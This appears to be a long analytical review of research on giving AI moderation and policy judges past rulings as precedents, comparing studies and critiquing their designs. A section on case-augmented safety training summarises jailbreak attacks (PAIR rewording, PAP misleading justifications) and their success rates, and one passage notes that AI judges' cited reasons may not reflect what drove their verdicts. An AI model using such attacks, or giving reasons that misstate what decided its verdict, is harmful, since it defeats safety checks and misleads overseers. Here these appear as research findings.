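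The language model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, selected precedents by assessing each past comment in a separate call. It received the new comment, the past comment and the moderator's decision on it, and had to label the past comment "relevant" or "not relevant". The model was instructed to think step by step and to treat a past decision as relevant if the new comment had some similarities to the old one.

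That is a much looser test than the one in step 2, which concerns critical differences. In Precedent E, a daughter puts the GPS watch on her father, who is of sound mind, without telling him. This precedent is relevant to the husband's request because it shows that the wife's dementia matters. But if the model labels it "relevant", the code counts it as a vote for violating, even though it implies that the verdict should be different when the person lacks the capacity to object. It would be better to ask the model whether the reason for the old ruling holds on the new facts.

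### Two tasks and five groups

Chen and Zhang compared their procedure with a judge given written rules but no precedents, using two tasks in which the right answer depends on a group's norms.

In the moderation task, the judge decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments from r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people discuss conflicts in their personal lives). The written rules were each community's published guidelines, and a decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done.

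In the toxicity task, the judge rated a social media post from 1 to 5. The right answer was the average rating from one of two groups of people, rounded to a whole number. One group had seen toxic posts but never been targeted by them, and the other had also been targeted. Chen and Zhang planned a third group with neither experience, but found nobody to recruit. The written rules were the instructions for the dataset's original annotators.

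The researchers recruited 35 people through Reddit advertisements aimed at the three communities and 60 through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Screening questions matched each person to a community or group. Each participant judged ten cases using either the rules or the 15 retrieved cases. The language model did the same tasks with the same materials.

The table shows how much more often the judges matched the right answer with precedents than with rules, in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

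| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 (0.010) | 23.6 (0.004) |
| Has seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 (0.019) | 20.8 (0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (0.045) | 23.9 (0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (0.029) | 32.9 (0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (0.721) | 10.6 (0.229) |

Precedents beat rules in four groups out of five, for people and for the model. Some individual results are fragile. A strict correction for running ten tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and only one result would pass. The people judging r/Coronavirus saw only ten comments between them. With the planned three people per comment, the gain of 23.3 points amounts to 7 more correct verdicts out of 30. Still, all ten differences favour precedents, and most are large, so luck alone is unlikely to explain them.

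A shortage of comments doesn't explain the exception, r/AmItheAsshole, because the people judging it saw 30 comments, more than for either of the other communities. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators were more permissive and tended to leave up doubtful comments, including stories that looked invented. If moderators resolve most doubts the same way, judges have less to learn from individual rulings. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that this explanation is a guess.

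### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang also estimated how accurate the verdicts would have been with 1, 3, 5 or 10 retrieved cases. They discarded any selected precedent that would have fallen outside the smaller set and recomputed the verdict, without rerunning the experiment.

Accuracy levelled off at about 3 cases for people who had seen toxic posts without being targeted and at about 5 for r/Coronavirus, but was still improving at 10 for r/Games. No increase from one set size to the next made a significant difference. The abstract's claim that larger sets are beneficial is stronger than these results support. The paper also gives the more cautious advice to avoid very small sets, because accuracy was erratic with 1 or 3 cases and sometimes fell.

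That follows partly from the procedure. With one retrieved case, the judge's selection has no effect. If the judge selects the case, its ruling becomes the verdict, and if the judge rejects it, the tie-break picks the same ruling. With three cases, a single unsuitable one that gets included can easily change the result of the count.

Chen and Zhang plotted two reference lines. One shows the accuracy of a perfect selector, which is often below 100% when few cases are retrieved because none of them has the right ruling. The other shows the accuracy of a plain vote by all the retrieved cases. The second matters more to a developer, because a plain vote takes almost no computation and the selection step is only worth adding if it does better. They do not discuss the size of the selection step's advantage over the vote.

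### Binding precedents against examples

When people judged a case with precedents, each person's judgment produced two answers. Code derived one from the precedents the person selected. The person gave the other after reviewing the retrieved cases, and could ignore their own selections. The two answers allow a comparison of binding and advisory precedents using the same people and cases.

Binding precedents beat the written rules in four groups, but the free answers did not beat the rules in any of those groups (p-values from 0.266 to 0.635). Chen and Zhang conclude that precedents need to be binding, and that showing people similar cases as examples is not enough.

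The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because both tests compare a method with the rules. For instance, a gain of 16 points over the rules could be significant and a gain of 10 points not, even if the difference between the two methods is mostly noise. A direct test of binding against free answers would settle it, but Chen and Zhang do not report one.

In r/AmItheAsshole, the result was reversed. The free answers beat the rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020), while the binding ones beat them by only 3.3, so the same people did much better when they could depart from the precedents they had selected. Perhaps they knew how lenient the moderators were and corrected for it, although the precedents ought to reflect that leniency too.

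Chen and Zhang's result on binding versus advisory precedents comes only from people. They did not test advisory precedents on the language model because they could not fit all the retrieved cases into one prompt. That limit may no longer apply, since the ModerationBench researchers later gave commercial models about 100 examples at a time.

### What the comparison favours

The design helps precedents mainly because the precedents and the right answers come from the same source. Chen and Zhang shuffled each group's decisions, then used a tenth of them as precedents and another tenth as test cases. The retrieved cases therefore reflect how that group really decides, including its unwritten habits and the moderators' repeated mistakes.

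Suppose a community's rules ban advertising, and its moderators also remove any comment that mentions a rival forum. A judge that applies the rules correctly will keep such a comment, and its decision will count as an error in the experiment. A judge with precedents will probably see similar comments that the moderators removed and remove this one too, which will count as correct. It has learned what the moderators do, rather than how to interpret "advertising" better.

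The written rules were even less likely to help in the toxicity task, because both groups shared a single set that couldn't explain why being a target changes how toxic a post seems. The right answers were also rounded averages. If half of a group rates a post 1 and the other half rates it 5, the right answer is 3, which nobody chose. An AI judge can learn how often a 3 comes up from past ratings but not from the written rules.

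This may also explain why binding precedents did better than free answers for those groups. A binding verdict is usually a number that the group gave to a similar post, while someone answering freely can go back to their own sense of what counts as a 4. Similarly, a Reddit user who thinks the moderators are too strict can act on that opinion in a free answer, but less easily when code takes the verdict from the moderators' rulings. If the people who wrote the rules had made the reference rulings, following the moderators so closely might have been a disadvantage.

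The shuffling gives a smaller advantage, because some precedents may date from after the case they help decide. A live system has only earlier rulings, and would do worse if a community's norms had shifted.

Precedents are still a good way for a platform to make new verdicts match the ones its moderators have been making, which is what Chen and Zhang tested. The study gives much less support to the claim that precedents help a judge work out what an ambiguous clause means. Supporting that claim would require reference rulings from someone who has authority over the clause and did not also supply the precedents.

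The design also never gives a judge both rules and precedents. When the language model used precedents, its prompt did not contain the community's guidelines, so the gains show the effect of replacing the rules with precedents. A developer who already has a policy in the prompt wants to know the effect of adding precedents to it, which the study doesn't measure. Chen and Zhang expect rules and precedents to complement each other.

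### How strongly language models follow precedent

People in Chen and Zhang's study seem to have made little use of precedents they were free to ignore. Language models may behave differently. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared a model with real judges on a task that other researchers had designed for people.

The task is a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The materials vary in whether they present the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agrees with a precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent but not to the sympathetic presentation. A press account in *Study* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that the model followed precedent in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for law students.

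The human results come from earlier experiments:

- **31 US federal judges.** Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave judges 55 minutes to decide the appeal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants.
- **91 US law students.** According to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), students at elite schools did the reverse of the judges. Their decisions went with the law and not with sympathy.
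- **299 judges in seven countries.** Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, varied how strongly a precedent favoured the defendant and again found no effect of precedent.

GPT-4o therefore behaved like the students. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited.

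The experiment uses a single appeal and a 2024 model, so it can't show how models treat precedent in general. Spamann and Klöhn also describe their precedent as weak, and a judge may reasonably give a weak precedent little weight. Following it closely is therefore not obviously better, and could be a fault in an AI judge. For example, Precedent A has a ruling but no reason, and a judge that follows it on every request involving a spouse and a tracker will get the husband's case wrong.

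Posner has since described a follow-up in a lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The case turned on which jurisdiction's law should apply. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This fits an experiment in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions. But both studies concern following legal rules, so they provide little evidence about precedent as such.

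Posner and Saran think the judges' departures are partly a strength, because a judge can avoid a bad outcome that the rules would produce. Policy owners may not want an AI judge to do this, since it has no authority of its own and may be one of thousands of copies. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), an interview with the law professor Nancy Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that when binding law forces a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", but may add a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. An AI judge could likewise follow a binding precedent and record an objection for the policy's owners to read.

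In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions and the precedent did not, yet their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the character. Posner has the same doubt about the reasons that AI systems give. So when an AI judge reads several precedents freely and cites Precedent D, the citation is poor evidence that D made the difference. In adopt-or-distinguish, the selected precedents do determine the verdict, though the judge could have selected them to reach a result it already preferred.

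### Advisory precedents with a strong pull

Yao and colleagues tested free reading on newer models, with a written policy in the prompt. They told the model to decide by applying the policy's criteria to the facts, so the past cases were advisory.

In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours, because an update removed the advertised co-operative mode. The policy guarantees refunds only under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. Without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in one of six tries. The researchers then added three similar requests, each of which deserved denial for a further reason, such as a ban for cheating. The model approved the refund in none of six tries when the rulings on all three were "deny", and in all six when the rulings were changed to "approve". One of its explanations for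 approving cited the similar past cases.

The model's conclusion is quite sensible if the records are accurate. If even a banned player got a refund for the missing mode, a customer with no ban has a stronger claim. This is the *a fortiori* reasoning of the result account. By the same reasoning, an "approve" on a weak request should count for more than an "approve" on a strong one, as it did in the main experiment. But the gap was about as large when the researchers showed the model no rulings and it had none to reason from.

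The effect also appeared in models other than DeepSeek. On policies invented for the study, switching the rulings raised approval by 54 points for DeepSeek and by 31 points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55 points to 37.5 in a paired test. Presenting the precedents in the user's message, in an assistant message or as the result of a lookup made no detectable difference.

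Advisory precedents were still much weaker than binding ones would have been. When all three precedents were correct approvals, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of the requests, down from 55.1% with no precedents. Chen and Zhang's procedure would have approved every request, since the retrieved rulings were unanimous. DeepSeek was right to depart from the precedents on requests that deserved denial, but the binding procedure would have done better on the rest.

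The finding that people gain from binding precedents may not carry over to models. People who could ignore the cases may have relied too much on their own opinions, while these models gave recorded rulings a lot of weight even though they didn't have to follow them. Making the precedents binding would increase that weight, and would help mainly if the selection step screened out the ones that don't apply.

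It is not clear that models are good at deciding whether to adopt or distinguish a precedent. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested language models on comparing a current case with a precedent, using a hierarchy of factors in the tradition of HYPO. The models were accurate on surface-level comparison, but scored between 65% and 92% on reasoning about the hierarchy and between 11% and 34% on tasks that combined the steps. Models have improved since, and deciding whether a moderation ruling applies is easier than a full legal analysis, but the scores dropped steeply on the skill needed to adopt or distinguish a precedent.

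Developers could help the judge select the right precedents by showing it the policy clause and the reason for each ruling, both of which Chen and Zhang's prompt left out. They could also have it choose before it sees the rulings, so that it can't favour precedents for their outcomes. For Precedent A, the judge would have to decide, without knowing which verdict its answer would support, whether a tracker hidden from a spouse who could object resembles a visible one on the dashboard of a woman who couldn't object.

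## What precedents add when the judge already has the full policy

Most of the evidence so far doesn't show whether adding precedents improves verdicts when the prompt already contains the written policy. Chen and Zhang replaced the written rules with precedents, and ModerationBench replaced most of the policy with examples. Yao and colleagues kept the policy but measured how much recorded rulings change a model's decisions, not whether the decisions improve.

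### The matched comparison

To answer the developer's question, a researcher has to run the same judge twice on the same cases, with the full policy and the same possible answers each time, and include precedents in only one of the runs.

Many judges have to name the clause that a post breaks, so the number of answers they can choose from affects their score. Suppose a policy has 20 clauses, which gives the judge 21 possible answers, counting "no violation". The system retrieves five precedents that fall under three of the clauses, and the developer offers the judge only those three clauses and "no violation". If the right answer is on this shorter list, a judge that guesses at random will be right one time in four instead of one in 21, so its score would go up even if it ignored every precedent.

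Mazzoni and Failla designed their experiments to separate these effects. One of their benchmarks, PluRule, consists of pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion. One comment in each pair broke a named rule of its community, and the benchmark treats the other as compliant. For each comment, the judge names the broken rule or answers "no rules broken". Exact-match accuracy is the share of comments for which this answer is right, and a judge that never flags anything scores 50%. These are the results for a model named Jev on the 2,829 pairs of the test set:

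| Materials in the prompt | Rules Jev can choose from | Exact-match accuracy | Violating comments with the right rule named | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | All | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Written rules | Only rules with past decisions in the training data | 54.7% | 24.1% | 85.3% |
| Written rules and precedents | All | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Precedents | Only rules among the retrieved precedents | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

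Shortening the list raised accuracy by 6.3 points without any precedents, more than the 5.2 points that precedents added to the full list. Jev named the right rule less often with precedents alone, so the 9.9-point gain from the top row to the bottom row does not show that precedents work better than rules. Many communities have few past decisions, so the right rule is often missing from a short list. Jev then tends to answer "no rules broken", which is correct for half of the comments.

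Shortening the list can also remove information the judge needs. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) study models that sort news reports using a codebook, the document in which social scientists define their categories. They point out that a drone strike seems to fit a category for assassinations unless the reader knows the codebook has a separate category for assassinations by drone. The clauses of a moderation policy often limit each other in the same way.

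### Jev and Laya

Mazzoni and Failla tested two "System One Models", TypeSafe AI's Jev and the open-source Laya. These models read instructions in ordinary language but don't generate text. They return a choice from a fixed list, a probability or a score, so they can't reason in writing before they answer.

The researchers tested four conditions: neither rules nor precedents, rules only, precedents only, and both. The precedents were the five past cases most similar to the new one, each shown with its decision but not the reason for it. On PluRule, the precedents had to come from the same community as the new case. The researchers gave both models the same shortened prompt because Laya can read less text than Jev. They also ran Jev with the complete prompt.

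The table compares a judge given only the rules with one given both rules and precedents. In both cases, the judge chooses from the full list of rules. HateModerate, the third test set, consists of 3,302 sentences that the judge must match to one of 41 Facebook policies on hate speech, or to none. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test set | Model | Exact-match accuracy, rules only | Rules and precedents | Gain in points |
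|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% | 12.35 |
| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% | −1.4 |
| PluRule, test set | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% | 5.20 |
| PluRule, test set | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% | 1.4 |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% | 22.20 |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% | 9.3 |

Jev's gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.0 points. The gains were somewhat smaller (11.7, 4.4 and 16.9 points) with the complete prompt, which a developer would normally use.

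Much of the gain is in naming the right rule rather than in detecting violations. Precedents raised Jev's accuracy on the simpler question of whether a comment broke any rule from 64.4% to 71.1% in the six large communities, and from 71.2% to 76.6% on HateModerate. With rules only, Jev often flagged a violation but cited the wrong rule, and the precedents corrected the citation. This is useful to a platform that has to tell users which rule they broke, but a developer who needs only "violating" or "compliant" should expect a gain of five to seven points on data like these.

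The gain on PluRule's test set was smaller, probably because that set includes many communities with few past decisions. For rules against reposting, the retrieved precedents included the right rule for only 12% of violations, and accuracy rose by about one point. For the benchmark's catch-all group of "other" rules, they included it for 63%, and accuracy rose by about nine points. Accuracy on civility rules rose by only three points, even though the precedents included the right rule about half the time. Jev already did better on civility than on any other kind of rule, which makes sense if most communities mean roughly the same thing by it. Precedents seem to help most with rules whose meaning a model could not guess.

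In the large communities, Jev could retrieve any other discussion in the data, including some that may have come after the comment it was judging. Mazzoni and Failla repeated the test on two sets of about 640 new pairs each and took precedents only from separate training data. Jev gained 11.4 points on one set and 12.9 on the other, so the larger pool doesn't explain the result.

Precedents also made Jev's confidence more useful. In those two sets, Jev returned a confidence of at least 0.8 on 34% of comments when it had only the rules, and 71% of those answers were right. With precedents added, it was that confident on 47% of comments, and 81% of those answers were right. A platform that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers could therefore automate more decisions with fewer mistakes.

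### Hiding the names of the policies

In one condition on HateModerate, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policies and replaced the policy names on the precedents with arbitrary codes. Precedents under the same policy shared a code, but nothing in the prompt explained what the policy prohibited. Jev reached an exact-match accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 51.6% with the full policy and precedents. On whether a sentence broke any policy, it scored 83.3% with the codes and 76.6% with the full policy and precedents.

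A judge can evidently do well on this benchmark by finding similar sentences and repeating their rulings. Replacing the codes with real names lowered Jev's accuracy on the yes/no question by five points. But the codes came with a short list of answers, which favours clearing a sentence. With the full policy and precedents, Jev named the right policy for 54.3% of violating sentences, compared with 40.7% with the codes. The written policy therefore helped Jev tell one kind of violation from another, but also caused more false alarms.

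False alarms are a large part of the HateModerate result. About 59% of the sentences violate a policy, but Jev's published scores imply that it flagged around 86% of them with only the rules and just under 80% with precedents. Precedents that include compliant cases can show a judge what not to flag, even if they don't help it understand the clauses any better.

As in Chen and Zhang's study, the precedents and the reference rulings come from the same source, so part of Jev's gain on PluRule may come from repeating the moderators' mistakes.

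### When precedents make a judge worse

Laya gained little from precedents on Reddit comments. It scored below 50% in both versions of the test, worse than if it had never flagged anything. On HateModerate, it flagged nearly every sentence with or without precedents, but its exact-match accuracy rose with precedents because it matched more of the violating sentences to the right policy.

Three other test sets contain posts labelled as harmful or harmless without a written policy, so they show how precedents affect a judge's general sense of harm. On OLID, a set of English tweets, the judges estimated the probability that each tweet was offensive. Jev's AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.816 with precedents, while Laya's fell from 0.800 to 0.702. Laya became worse at telling offensive tweets from harmless ones, and changing the threshold could not fix this. About a third of the tweets are offensive,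 and Laya flagged 34% of all the tweets without precedents and 74% with them.

Results on HateXplain, another set of posts, show that F1 can hide this kind of damage. With precedents, Laya's F1 rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, close to guessing, and it flagged 97% of the posts. When violations are common, a judge can get a respectable F1 by flagging nearly everything, because it misses very few violations. On the text version of ModerationBench, however, precedents improved the ranking for both models.

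Results from two models aren't enough to show which property of a judge determines whether it benefits from precedents. A model that can reason in writing might also use precedents differently from either of them, since Yao and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the influence of recorded rulings on DeepSeek.

### Codebooks with and without examples

Social scientists have run the same comparison with codebooks, whose entries work much like the clauses of a policy. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models that were given a codebook, with or without the most similar texts that people had already labelled. The models sorted sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy categories, reports of US protests into 8 and reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12. The scores are weighted F1, the average of each category's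 F1, with common categories counting for more.

| Model and prompt | Manifestos | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, codebook | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral-7B, codebook and examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B, examples alone | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook and examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
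| Llama-3.3-70B, examples alone | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |

Examples helped a lot on the manifestos and the violence reports but made little difference to the protest reports, where Llama did slightly worse with them. The protest categories have names like "rally" and "march", so the models probably needed less help with them. Only similar examples were useful, and examples chosen at random lowered the scores in every comparison.

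Examples alone scored at least as well as examples with the codebook in five of the six pairs, and 0.001 lower in the other. The comparison isn't fully matched, because a model given only examples chooses from the answers that appear in them, which is a shorter list. The models also may not have needed to interpret the examples. On the two tasks with large gains, a plain vote among the retrieved texts, with no language model, recovered between 74% and 93% of the improvement.

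Mishra and colleagues also checked whether the models apply the written definitions. They moved each definition to a different category's label, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model that follows the text would then answer "assassination" when it reads about a riot. Mistral-7B followed the moved definitions on 11% of the protest reports, 13% of the violence reports and 3% of the manifesto sentences. It gave the original label on 56%, 21% and 30%, respectively. Most of the time, the model either relied on what the label's name usually means or got the answer wrong altogether.

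In the matched comparison, the judge that has the full policy may be making little use of it. Precedents have more room to improve the score of a judge that applies written text poorly, though a weaker judge doesn't always benefit more. The larger Llama model started with higher scores than Mistral on two tasks and about the same score on the third, and gained less from examples on all three. A recent frontier model might gain less still. But Jev was much better than Laya at applying rules and also gained more from precedents.

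### Which parts of the policy text help

Halterman and Keith propose a standard format for codebook entries that makes such questions easier to study. Each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what the category includes and excludes, and a positive and a negative example. Their entry for "riot" defines it as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, with a note that neither group can be a state force. The negative example is a report of a mob beating police officers during a raid on a gambling den, and the entry explains that this is a "violent political demonstration" instead because police were involved. The example and its explanation serve the same purpose as a precedent with a recorded reason.

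When a codebook is split into separate parts, a researcher can delete one at a time and rerun the model. According to Mishra and colleagues, Halterman and Keith's tests showed that removing parts can change performance substantially. The tests used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the judges a company would use today.

Two studies of AI graders added or removed the examples and changed nothing else. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) used a grader that scores student essays with a detailed rubric and three scored examples. Without the examples, the grader's agreement with human graders on one set of essays fell from 0.663 to 0.503, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Examples are especially useful for this task because a rubric can describe a good essay without showing how strict the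 graders are. A judge that assigns severity levels has a similar problem, but a judge that answers only yes or no has less to calibrate.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, reports a smaller benefit. Adding a few short examples in brackets to each human-written grading criterion improved agreement between the AI judge and human graders by 3–4% on a two-level scale and 2–3% on a three-level scale. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, agreement fell by 15–20%. He and colleagues had a similar problem when a model rewrote rules and changed what some of them required. Added text helps only if it matches what the policy's owners meant.

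### Five examples for each criterion

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested precedents on small models that check AI replies against legal requirements. The test set has 49 prompt-reply pairs, divided among five criteria: transparency, privacy, human oversight, manipulation and prompt injection (instructions planted in a request to override the system's own). Each criterion has four yes/no questions. The transparency questions include whether the reply acknowledges its limits and whether it separates established facts from estimates. Dussert wrote the questions, drawing on the EU AI Act and guidance from French regulators, as well as the reference answers.

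Adding five annotated examples for each criterion to the judge's prompt changed agreement with the reference answers by these amounts, measured on 44 cases:

| Judge | Agreement without examples (all 49 cases) | Change with examples, in points |
|---|---|---|
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | +11.8 |
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | +5.1 |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | −0.2 |

Agreement for qwen3:1.7b rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection and fell by 30 on human oversight, which its overall result doesn't show. The same kind of precedent can therefore raise a judge's agreement on one clause and lower it on another, so a developer would have to check each clause separately.

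Most of these gains are within the margin of error. Dussert estimates a margin of about 15 points either way for a criterion with ten cases, and closer to 30 after accounting for the correlation between the four answers about each case. The same arithmetic for all 44 cases gives a margin of roughly 7 to 14 points on each overall rate. Comparing the same cases with and without examples would normally be more precise, but changing only the order of the four questions lowered phi4-mini's overall agreement by 11.2 points, which is about as large as the best gain from adding examples.

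Some of the gain could also be spurious. Five examples for each of five criteria make 25, but 44 of the 49 cases remained in the test. If the examples came from those 49 cases, some test cases would have appeared in the prompt with their answers.

Unlike the moderation benchmarks, the test set includes deliberately ambiguous cases with a written reason for each ruling. In one, a user is thinking of leaving therapy after two years without progress. The reply sympathises, says that progress is sometimes less visible from the inside, and suggests talking to the therapist before deciding. Dussert rules that the reply exploits the user's vulnerability, but notes that expert annotators might disagree. Such a case can show whether precedents bring a judge closer to the policy author's reading of a clause. However, the reported gains combine the ambiguous cases with clear violations and clearly compliant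 replies, so they don't show which kind of case improved.

### Training on cases instead of showing them

All of these studies put the precedents in the prompt. A developer can also train a model on cases, so that it needs no precedents when it decides. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tried this with models that decide whether to answer a user's request. These models apply a safety policy to the request, not to another model's reply, but the reasoning is much the same.

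Jin and colleagues start from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about detailed written safety rules before it replies. They worry that long rules make a model rigid. For example, an instructor might want students to attack a simple website they host themselves, as a cybersecurity exercise. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the exercise is harmless. Their alternative, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), has four steps.

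1. **Sample a request.** The training set contains 500 harmful requests from a public dataset.
2. **Generate an answer.** The prompt gives the model a short rule, such as to reflect on social norms and the law, along with illustrative cases for that type of harm. The model writes out its reasoning and then replies.
3. **Score the answer.** The model receives −1 for complying with the request, 0 for refusing without any reasoning, and 1 for refusing with reasoning.
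4. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The researchers compared this with simpler training, in which the model imitates about 500 written answers. In one version the answers reasoned from long rules, and in another they reasoned from the short rule and cases. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewording the request until it succeeds or runs out of tries. In the PAP attack, the request comes with a misleading justification.

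| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Imitation, long rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

CADA did best on both models and both attacks, though Deepthought remained very vulnerable to PAIR. CADA also didn't make the models more reluctant to help. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company, Llama's answer rate went from 88.0% before training to 89.1% after, and Deepthought's went from 88.8% to 91.2%. Imitating answers based on cases lowered both models' rates by two or three points. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

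Jin and colleagues conclude that cases work better than rule-heavy instructions, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cases. The versions with cases also had much shorter rules, and they didn't test short rules alone or long rules with cases. Shorter rules might explain the whole difference between the two imitation methods. CADA's further advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which they didn't apply to the long-rules version. The scoring in step 3 also doesn't check whether the model's reasoning is related to the cases, since any reasoning that ends in a refusal gets the full score.

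They also compared long rules in the prompt with a short rule and cases, without training. The short rule with cases resisted attacks better on all three models tested. But on both Llama models, long rules made both attacks, PAIR and PAP, more successful than they were with no safety prompt. The short rule with cases did the same, except under PAP on Llama-3-70B, where 38.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.3% with no safety prompt. Under PAIR, Llama-3-8B complied with 44% of harmful requests with no safety prompt, 78% with long rules, and 72% with the short rule and cases. A prompt that guides a weak model through its safety reasoning may give an attacker more to argue with. Replacing the long rules with a short rule and cases usually reduced the increase in successful attacks only a little.

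Training on rulings may also teach a model to reproduce them without following the written policy more closely. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on human-labelled texts and repeated their test with the moved definitions. Training made both models more likely to give the original label on all three codebooks, by 5 to 29 points. It made them reliably more likely to follow the moved definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and codebook, by two points. A judge trained on a platform's past rulings could similarly keep applying an old definition after the platform has rewritten the clause.

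### Agreement between judges

Precedents might also make judges more consistent with each other, or make one judge more consistent from run to run, even where nobody can say which verdict is correct. There is less evidence on this than on accuracy.

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) reports that the quality and consistency of a judge's evaluations improved significantly as the number of examples in its prompt grew. But the examples were evaluations that a model had written earlier with no examples in its prompt. They could make the judge's scores steadier without adding any information from the people who wrote the criteria. Similarly, if a policy judge's case library were filled with its own past verdicts, its first guess about an unclear clause would become the standard for later verdicts.

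Yao and colleagues' refund example shows how easily precedents can make a judge consistent in either direction. DeepSeek gave the same verdict in every run when the precedents were marked "deny", and the opposite verdict in every run when the same precedents were marked "approve". A measure of agreement between runs would give it a perfect score in both cases.

Clearer wording can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested an automatic procedure that clarifies a scoring rubric without using human ratings. On a set of summaries, the procedure increased agreement between AI judges by more than adding random clauses did, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On two other datasets, agreement between judges did not increase by the minimum amount the researchers had set in advance. The study used no precedents, but judges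 that share a set of precedents could also agree more without becoming more accurate.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) is more relevant because it examines how the selection of examples affects a judge on tasks where even trained raters often disagree. However, it measures agreement with people, and a judge can agree more with the average rater while still differing from other judges.

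None of these experiments measured agreement on ambiguous policy clauses with and without precedents. The method of He and colleagues could be used to do this. A researcher could take the 20 rules on which their panel disagreed most, have the policy's owners write rulings on a few conversations for each, and give the same rulings to every judge on the panel. Comparing the entropy of the panel's verdicts on new conversations with and without the rulings would show whether the precedents reduced disagreement.

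The researcher would also need the owners' rulings on some of the new conversations, written before anyone sees the judges' verdicts. Every judge might call the husband's request to track his wife's car "violating" when given Precedents A and C, and "compliant" when given Precedents D and E. The entropy would be 0 in both cases, so it would not show which verdict matches the owners' ruling.

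## When the judge copies surface features of the examples

A judge with Precedents A and C in its prompt might rule the husband's dashboard tracker violating because it compared the facts and decided, mistakenly, that his wife's dementia makes no difference. It might also do so because both precedents have that verdict, or because all three requests mention a tracker. In the last two cases it has copied a surface feature, something about the examples that has no bearing on whether a reply complies. The verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened, and neither will a test set if most of its tracker cases are violations.

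Judges can copy in at least four ways.

| What the judge follows | Monitoring example |
|---|---|
| The most common ruling | Three of the four precedents are violating. A man asks how to open the link his brother sent so that he could follow the brother's marathon. The judge flags the reply. |
| The last rulings shown | Two compliant precedents come first and two violating ones last. The judge flags the marathon reply, but clears it if the developer reverses the order. |
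| The topic or wording | Precedent A concerns a tracker on a spouse's car. The judge flags the reply to the husband, whose wife has dementia. |
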